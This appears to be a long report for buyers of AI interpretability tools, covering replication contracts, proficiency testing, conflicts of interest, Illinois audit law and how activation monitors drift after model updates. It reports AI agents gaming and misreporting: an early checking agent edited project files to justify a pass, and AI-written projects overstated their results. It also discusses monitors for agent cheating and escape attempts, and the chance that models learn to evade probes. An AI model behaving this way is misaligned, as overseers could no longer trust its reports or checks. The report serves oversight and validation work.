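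The Institute of Medicine recommended that researchers lock every computational step of such a test, then confirm it on samples that were not used to build it. Where possible, they should not know the patients' outcomes until they have applied the locked test. They should also disclose their data and code, and if they substantially change the test during a trial, they may have to start the trial again. The Duke team had done little of this. For example, it had checked the cisplatin test on ovarian cancer but used it to choose treatment for lung cancer.

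Goodfire says it found a new kind of biomarker, or measurable sign of disease, for Alzheimer's by studying the internals of a biological AI model. Rerunning the analysis on the same patients would check only the calculation. Doctors would also need results from separately recruited groups of patients, at clinics that handle samples differently, because handling can leave patterns that resemble signs of disease. The strongest check would be for another research group to measure the biomarker with ordinary laboratory methods, without the AI model. Before relying on the claim, a buyer should ask Goodfire which patient groups have been used and who ran each analysis.

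### Two explanations of one small network

The contradictory papers that Lan and colleagues cite in their case for audits studied a network with one hidden layer that learns to combine two shuffles of five items into one. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda (2023) concluded that the network converts each shuffle into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the setup and concluded that the network finds the answer by elimination. In this account, each neuron corresponds to a set of shuffles, such as all those that move item 1 to position 5. The neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined shuffle is in the set, so it fires only when the answer is outside the set. Enough of these neurons together leave one possible answer.

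Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both papers had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. The matrices rearrange a small set of learned points, and this structure explains both earlier observations. Lan and colleagues go too far in calling the two accounts incomparable, since Wu and colleagues compared them directly.

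They also tested the explanations in a new way, using a computer program that calculated a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy from each explanation, without trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. A more complete explanation should give a higher guarantee or a faster calculation. On 100 trained networks, the elimination account never guaranteed more than 0% accuracy. The new account guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks and nothing for the rest. Many of the networks without a guarantee turned out not to fit the new account, so the test had exposed a gap in the researchers' own understanding.

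Stander and colleagues had supported their elimination account by intervening on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network to which the account could not apply, and the results still seemed to support it. Passing an intervention test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A proof that gives only a low guarantee does not disprove an explanation, because the calculation may be too pessimistic. Such proofs are far from practical for a commercial language model, but the case shows the value of checking a mechanism with a method its discoverers did not use.

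### Audits by the research community and by AI agents

Lan and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Martian, want such checks to continue after publication. They propose a public platform for failed replications, partial results and criticisms that are too small for a paper of their own. Experts would turn the lessons into guidelines, and a tracking system would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A buyer can already use the tracking idea by asking a vendor to list the experiments behind each sales claim. If an experiment fails to replicate, the buyer will know which claims to stop relying on.

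AI agents can do some of the checking. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reads an interpretability project, runs its code and tries to reproduce its results. They tried it on 30 projects, ten written by people and 20 by AI agents. Over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the evidence supported the conclusions. One AI-written project claimed strong support for a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another calculated a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it used only the first 20 examples. The full data gave 0.72. A project written by people reported tests of resistance to attack but did not include their code.

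Many of these failures came from missing software packages or code that no longer ran, and a check counted as failed if the agent failed it in any of three attempts, so the rates do not mean that 90% of the findings were false. The agent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of judgments. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, as well as 51 they had missed. Agreement fell to about 45% on average for versions of the agent that could not run the code, which is a strong reason for a buyer to insist on working code and not just a report. The comparison with experts is limited because only one person reviewed each project and the reviewers were study authors. Early versions of the agent also sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass.

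In *Mechanist* (August 2026), Wang, Fang and colleagues gave three AI systems a claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers. They withheld the papers and their code, so each system had to design its own experiment. Human experts then scored the attempts.

| Aspect of the attempt | Score of the researchers' own system, Mechanist |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Design of the experiment | 83.3% |
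| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of the results | 86.5% |

Mechanist scored about 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code, a general programming agent, and 31 to 38 points higher than an earlier system called AI Scientist. It did less well on claims about safety, scoring 67.4% to Claude Code's 48.2%. The percentages measure the quality of the attempts, not how many of the 16 claims held up, so a careful attempt that contradicted a paper could still score well. The design suits commercial claims because an AI system that has never had access to the vendor's code must devise its own test, and the answer cannot be in its training data if the vendor has never published it.

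### Terms for a commercial replication

Most of the failures at Duke correspond to something that a buyer can put in a contract.

| Term | What the contract should require | What went wrong at Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | The vendor deposits the tool, its threshold and its settings before the test, and any change restarts the test | The team used different thresholds for breast and ovarian tumours |
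| Pass marks | Both sides register the minimum results before anyone sees the data | The papers did not explain how the team had chosen its thresholds |
| Hidden cases | The replicator keeps the test cases and answers from the vendor until the scores are final | The papers did not say that the team was unaware of patients' outcomes when it made its predictions |
| Access | The replicator gets the activations and full methods under a confidentiality agreement that covers the data but not the verdict | The outside reviewers could not find the methods in enough detail to replicate the papers |
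| Payment | The fee is the same whatever the result | Some investigators held patents on the tests or had ties to companies that would sell them |
| Publication | The replicator publishes the result by a fixed date, including a failure or an abandoned test | University leaders kept new evidence of errors from the reviewers |

Suppose the vendor claims that its monitor flags at least 80% of cheating runs and at most 2% of honest ones. The contract might require the monitor to flag at least 150 of 200 cheating runs and no more than 50 of 2,000 honest runs. If the runs are independent, a monitor whose true detection rate is 80% has about a 3% chance of failing the first requirement, and one whose true rate is 70% has about a 7% chance of meeting it. The completed reporting form would show the replicator's counts beside the vendor's.

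If the developer of a closed model refuses to let activations leave its computers, it can run the frozen tool on the replicator's inputs and return only the scores. The replicator should include some repeated inputs and some with obvious answers, to check that the developer ran the tool. If the vendor has to refit a probe to the buyer's model, the contract should also freeze the fitting procedure and provide separate examples for fitting.

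The main obstacle is cost. Labelling 2,200 runs takes almost 1,500 hours of work if two engineers each spend 20 minutes per record. Several buyers could share the expense.

### Proficiency testing

Medical laboratories share the cost of independent checks through proficiency testing. An organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories without revealing what the samples contain, then compares the results. For most regulated tests, American laboratories receive at least five samples three times a year. They must handle the samples like patients' specimens, and may not discuss results with one another before the deadline or send the samples to another laboratory.

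An organiser could do the same for monitors by sending every vendor activations from the same 500 agent records. Vendors would first need labelled examples from the same model to fit their probes. Each vendor would then return its flags by a deadline, and the organiser would publish every vendor's error rates. Each round would need new records, because vendors could train on the old ones.

Proficiency testing can show that a laboratory carries out an accepted measurement properly, but not that the measurement is worth making. If vendors had all trained their probes on the same public examples of models told to lie, the probes would probably miss the same lies, so agreement among them would be poor evidence of accuracy. The test organiser therefore needs an answer key based on evidence other than the tools' readings.

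### When investors and customers build the models

Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, and OpenAI is a customer that explored buying it. Both companies build models that Goodfire's tools could be used to evaluate, which gives them mixed interests. An investor gains if the tools appear to work, and a customer that has cited a tool to defend its safety measures has a reason not to discover that the tool fails. This does not show that Goodfire's results are wrong, and both companies also have good reason to want accurate tools, because undetected faults in their models could cost them far more than an investment.

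OpenAI's rules on disclosure and cool-off periods, and Goodfire's plan to publish some findings, address part of the problem. Disclosure lets readers take a conflict of interest into account but does not remove it, and when a company publishes only some of its findings, readers don't know what the others show.

Duke had a conflict-of-interest process too, and it failed partly because investigators disagreed about what counted as a conflict. According to the Institute of Medicine, some thought a conflict began with a patent application, while others thought it began with a relationship with a company or a marketable product. A member of the board that monitored the trials had previously worked with some of the lead investigators on closely related research. The university also had its own reputation and that of a senior scientist to protect.

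A replication contract should list the ties that disqualify a replicator, such as shares, patents, acquisition talks and recent employment. A replicator only needs to disclose trivial ties. For instance, Bai and colleagues' agent runs on free Goodfire software that records code and its output, which gives Goodfire no obvious influence over the verdicts. A vendor or its investor can still pay for a replication, as long as someone else chooses the replicator and neither the vendor nor the investor can block the report.

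### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois has put some of these terms into law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 1 January 2028. A large frontier developer is a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must also give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

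The rule on financial interests would apparently prevent Goodfire from auditing Anthropic for as long as Anthropic owns part of it.

Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to compliance with the Act's obligations in general and to the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026), which quotes the statute, limits the compliance audit to the section on frontier AI frameworks. A framework is the developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Morrison Foerster's list of the main subjects a framework must cover includes risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but not interpretability.

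The audit could still cover interpretability evidence indirectly. If a developer states in its framework that it uses activation monitors to detect attempts to escape its control, the auditor can check that the monitors are running, but a compliance audit need not establish whether their readings are correct. If the developer leaves the monitors out of its framework, the auditor has even less to check. A vendor has no audit duty of its own unless it is also a large frontier developer.

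Customers could close some of this gap by asking developers to include independent replication in their frameworks. If a developer then skipped the replication, it would violate its own framework, and Illinois could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

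## Testing again when the model or the tool changes

An update in April can make a vendor's error rates wrong even if an outside laboratory confirmed them in March. The rates apply only to the version of the tool, the version of the model and the kind of use that the laboratory tested. For example, a probe's weights and threshold are set for one model's activations. Further training changes those activations, so the same text gets a different score and may cross the threshold.

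Suppose the scores of harmless records follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the vendor sets the threshold at 2.33 to flag 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1, the same threshold flags about 9%. The ranking of harmful and harmless records doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same. A vendor who rechecked only the AUROC would miss the problem, and the buyer's reviewers would receive about nine times as many false alarms.

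### Changes that call for a new test

| Change | What may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or a new release of the model | The probe's direction, its threshold and the labels of features |
| Compression, such as storing each weight in fewer bits | Usually little, but the threshold may need adjusting |
| A new system prompt, or new software tools for an agent | The usual scores of harmless runs, and the list of ways the agent can misbehave |
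| A new language or task | Both error rates, since the earlier test included no such inputs |
| A relabelled or retrained set of features | Every result that relied on the old labels, even if the model is the same |
| A moved threshold | Both error rates, though the vendor can recalculate them from stored scores |

### How well probes survive an update

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the broadest test so far. Duan trained probes on two open models, updated the models in up to 12 ways, and scored the unchanged probes again. The 2,520 results cover four kinds of probe at six layers. AUROC fell by at least 0.05, which Duan counted as a big drop, for 0.8–3.3% of probes after compression alone and 43–54% after fine-tuning. About one in seven probes on fine-tuned models fell below an AUROC of 0.70, which Duan considers unusable.

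Probes that detect personal information had big performance drops in 57% of results, compared with only 8% for probes trained to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. New probes trained on the updated models recovered nearly all the lost performance, so the models usually still represented the information, but in a different direction.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes for harmful prompts to flag 1% of harmless ones, then kept the threshold fixed while replacing the model with a publicly released successor. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one, although the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. In the comparison where the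 rate fell by more than half, between two versions of Mistral's chat model, the probe's detection rate also fell, from 74% to 37%.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports more encouraging results for AUROC. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to each model's chat version and to a reasoning model trained from the same base. On the main test, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. A probe is affected only by changes along its own direction, so the angle was a poor guide to whether the probe still worked. But at their default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models.

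Duan's drops may be larger partly because Duan reported every layer tested and read only the last token of the prompt, while the other two studies chose the best layer and averaged over several tokens. Some fine-tuning also leaves a probe's direction almost unchanged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes retrained on 30 versions of a model, each fine-tuned to play a different persona, had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original probe.

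Moving a probe to an unrelated model is harder because the two models' activations have different coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred shared examples, which gives every model the same coordinates. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance. But on one set of trivia questions, AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.725, so only about 58% of the advantage remained. A vendor can use this method to start work on a new model but still needs to test the transferred probe on it.

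### Repairing a probe

Duan's repair runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. Judged by AUROC, it worked in all 111 cases that needed it. Shire and Kim found that such maps preserved the ranking but often left the false positive rate wrong. With one way of fitting the map, the rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case.

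They had more success resetting the threshold. In the nine comparisons where they tried this, rescoring stored harmless prompts and choosing a new threshold brought the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This needs no new labels, but it controls only the false positive rate. The vendor still needs labelled harmful examples to measure how many harmful cases the probe misses at the new threshold.

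### Sparse autoencoders on changed models

An SAE often still reconstructs activations well after its model has changed. In a 2024 study that Tsatsos cites, researchers replaced a chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. On Mistral 7B, an SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85%, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%. On an early Gemma model, though, the base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. In a 2026 study that Tsatsos also cites, base SAEs reconstructed chat activations 7–8% worse, and their features fired in different patterns. Compression may be easier to handle. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports that pruning an SAE in the same way as its model could work as well as training a new one.

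Good reconstruction does not show that the labels are still right. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) retrained two small models five times, each time on text the model had written, and compared them with models retrained on ordinary text. The original SAEs became steadily worse at reconstruction. Adapting them to each new model reversed most of this decline. But on Pythia, one of the two models, the best few features still identified concepts less well than in the comparison model, although all the features together did about as well as before.

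This can happen because two features at right angles can both turn by 45° within the same plane and still reconstruct the same activations, but a concept that one feature used to carry alone is then split between them. Training only on a model's own text is an extreme update, and the other model, Gemma, showed no consistent loss of this kind. Still, a vendor who adapts an SAE should retest every label the buyer relies on.

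### Change plans agreed in advance

Makers of medical software face the same problem, and US regulators can approve some changes in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker should submit a plan containing the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then introduce the listed changes without a new application for each. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also explains which changes still need a new application.

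A plan for the programming monitor could allow the vendor to refit the probe to each minor release of the agent's model. The plan would set in advance the fitting procedure, the pass marks and the rule for choosing the threshold. It would also name the most likely harm, such as the monitor missing one kind of cheating. Selling the monitor for customer-service conversations would fall outside the plan and require a new study.

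The IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft dated 7 April, describes considerations for manufacturers of medical AI, from design to retirement. It is not regulation. It lists the risk that a device's performance declines when a supplier changes the general-purpose model inside it, and advises manufacturers to look at the supplier's version history and update schedule. Buyers who rent a closed model have the same difficulty and should require the developer to announce every update before it takes effect.

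The draft also calls for version control, so that a maker can return to an earlier version if an update fails. For an interpretability tool, restoring the old probe alone would not help, because it fits the old model. The developer has to restore the old model too, or have people review the runs until a new probe passes its tests.

### A schedule for retesting

The IMDRF draft separates continuous monitoring from structured studies of real-world performance. A buyer can similarly run a small fixed test at every update and a full study at major ones.

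| Occasion | Test |
|---|---|
| Every update to the model, tool, system prompt or software tools | Score 1,000 honest and 200 cheating records again before the update goes live |
| A failed fixed test | Reset the threshold or refit the probe, then test on a second set that the vendor has not seen |
| A new base model, language, task or purpose, or training aimed at the monitored behaviour | Full study with new runs, new labels and difficult harmless cases |
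| Six months without a major update | Smaller study on recent traffic |

For a monitor that should flag 2% of honest records, 30 or more flags among the 1,000 honest records could count as a failure. A monitor whose true rate is still 2% would fail this test about 2% of the time, and one whose rate has doubled would fail about 95% of the time. For the cheating records, the buyer can reuse the pass mark of 150 out of 200 from the replication contract. Fewer than ten flags among the honest records should also prompt an investigation, because a monitor that now flags fewer records probably misses more cheating.

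Repeating the tests should be practical even for developers who update their models often. Labelling is the main expense, and the labels on old records remain valid, so each repeat costs little more than the computing. Duan also trained a predictor that ranks probes by their risk of failure before testing, but warns that it cannot replace measurement. The ranking could help a company with hundreds of probes decide which to test first.

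The fixed test shows how the tool reads old runs through the new model. Its more serious limitation is that the new model may cheat in ways that no old run contains, so a major update needs new runs. The buyer should also regularly replace some of the fixed records and keep them hidden from the vendor.

### When the reading becomes a reward

Training a model on a tool's readings can undermine the tool's validation. Suppose a probe approves 500 of a model's 1,000 corrections, and 450 of those are good. After the developer rewards the model for approved corrections, the probe approves 900, of which 630 are good. The model has improved, but by less than the approval rate suggests, and the share of approved corrections that are wrong has tripled from 10% to 30%. This can happen because training favours anything that raises the score, including wording that the probe overrates.

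Goodfire used probes in this way to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one set of probes finds doubtful claims in the answers of Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each claim, and other probes score its retractions and corrections to provide the reward. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the model making fewer false claims unaided, so most of the benefit depends on the probes continuing to run.

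The team sensibly ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text, so the model in training could not raise its reward by altering its own activations. It could still do so by changing its wording, so the team also had Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, judge whether claims were true. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 and 63.6), so it had not improved just by saying less. The reward probes also selected good corrections about equally well from the trained model's activations and from the frozen copy's, though this comparison used a single run.

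The probe that classifies claims as hallucinated had an AUROC of 0.94 in its original validation. On the trained model, 85% of the monitoring system's flags were correct, but the system caught only 56% of hallucinations. Training may not have caused the misses, because the two results use different measures and the second test also relied on another probe to locate the claims. Still, a buyer who had seen only the 0.94 would have been surprised that the system missed so many hallucinations.

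Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might teach a model to evade the probes. Their final measure was also not fully independent of the probes, because Gemini did the final grading and had labeled the probes' training data with much the same prompts and software. If Gemini wrongly accepted some type of claim, the probes could learn the error, the reward could reinforce it, and the final grading could miss it. The team reduced this risk by checking samples by hand. A buyer should ask for a larger check by people or a different model, using new questions and sources not used in the training. A second probe fitted to the same labels would not be enough.

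### Surveillance after purchase

The work people give an agent changes even when the model and the tool don't, so the buyer needs to keep measuring how often the tool fails to flag a run it should have flagged. A random sample of unflagged runs would have to be very large to measure this, so it is better to read a larger share of the runs that scored just below the threshold and then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

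Suppose the monitor correctly flags 1,120 cheating runs in a month and leaves 100,000 runs unflagged, 10,000 of them with scores just below the threshold. Engineers read 500 of those 10,000 and find 10 cases of cheating, which suggests about 200 in the whole group. They also read 500 of the other 90,000 and find one case, which suggests about 180. The monitor would then have caught 1,120 of about 1,500 cheating runs, or 75%, less than the 80% the vendor promised. But the estimate of 180 depends on a single case, and the true number among those 90,000 runs could be anywhere from about 30 to 1,000. Six months of similar results would narrow the range to about 80 to 390 a month.

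The log should include every confirmed error. The IMDRF draft suggests recording inputs, outputs, times, users' actions and model versions. For a monitor, the log should also include the reviewers' verdict and how they reached it. The draft also treats frequent overrides by doctors as a reason to investigate, even when the software seems to be working. If engineers begin to dismiss most flags without reading the records, the monitor no longer informs their decisions, whatever its error rates.

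An error that one customer finds probably affects others using the same versions. The contract should therefore require the vendor to notify all of them by a fixed deadline, describing the type of failure without revealing anyone's records. Each customer can then search its own unflagged runs for the same failure. Under the IMDRF draft, makers should similarly give users information at each update.

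The draft recommends deciding in advance which results will trigger an investigation or a change to the product. A contract can also state when the vendor must withdraw a claim. It could require this if the whole confidence interval for sensitivity lies below the promised 80%, if the full study after a major update misses its deadline, or if a developer has trained the model on the tool's readings without validating them again. The vendor may need to withdraw the claim for only one language or one kind of cheating. Until a new test supports the claim, the buyer should bring back whatever human review the monitor had replaced for the affected runs.
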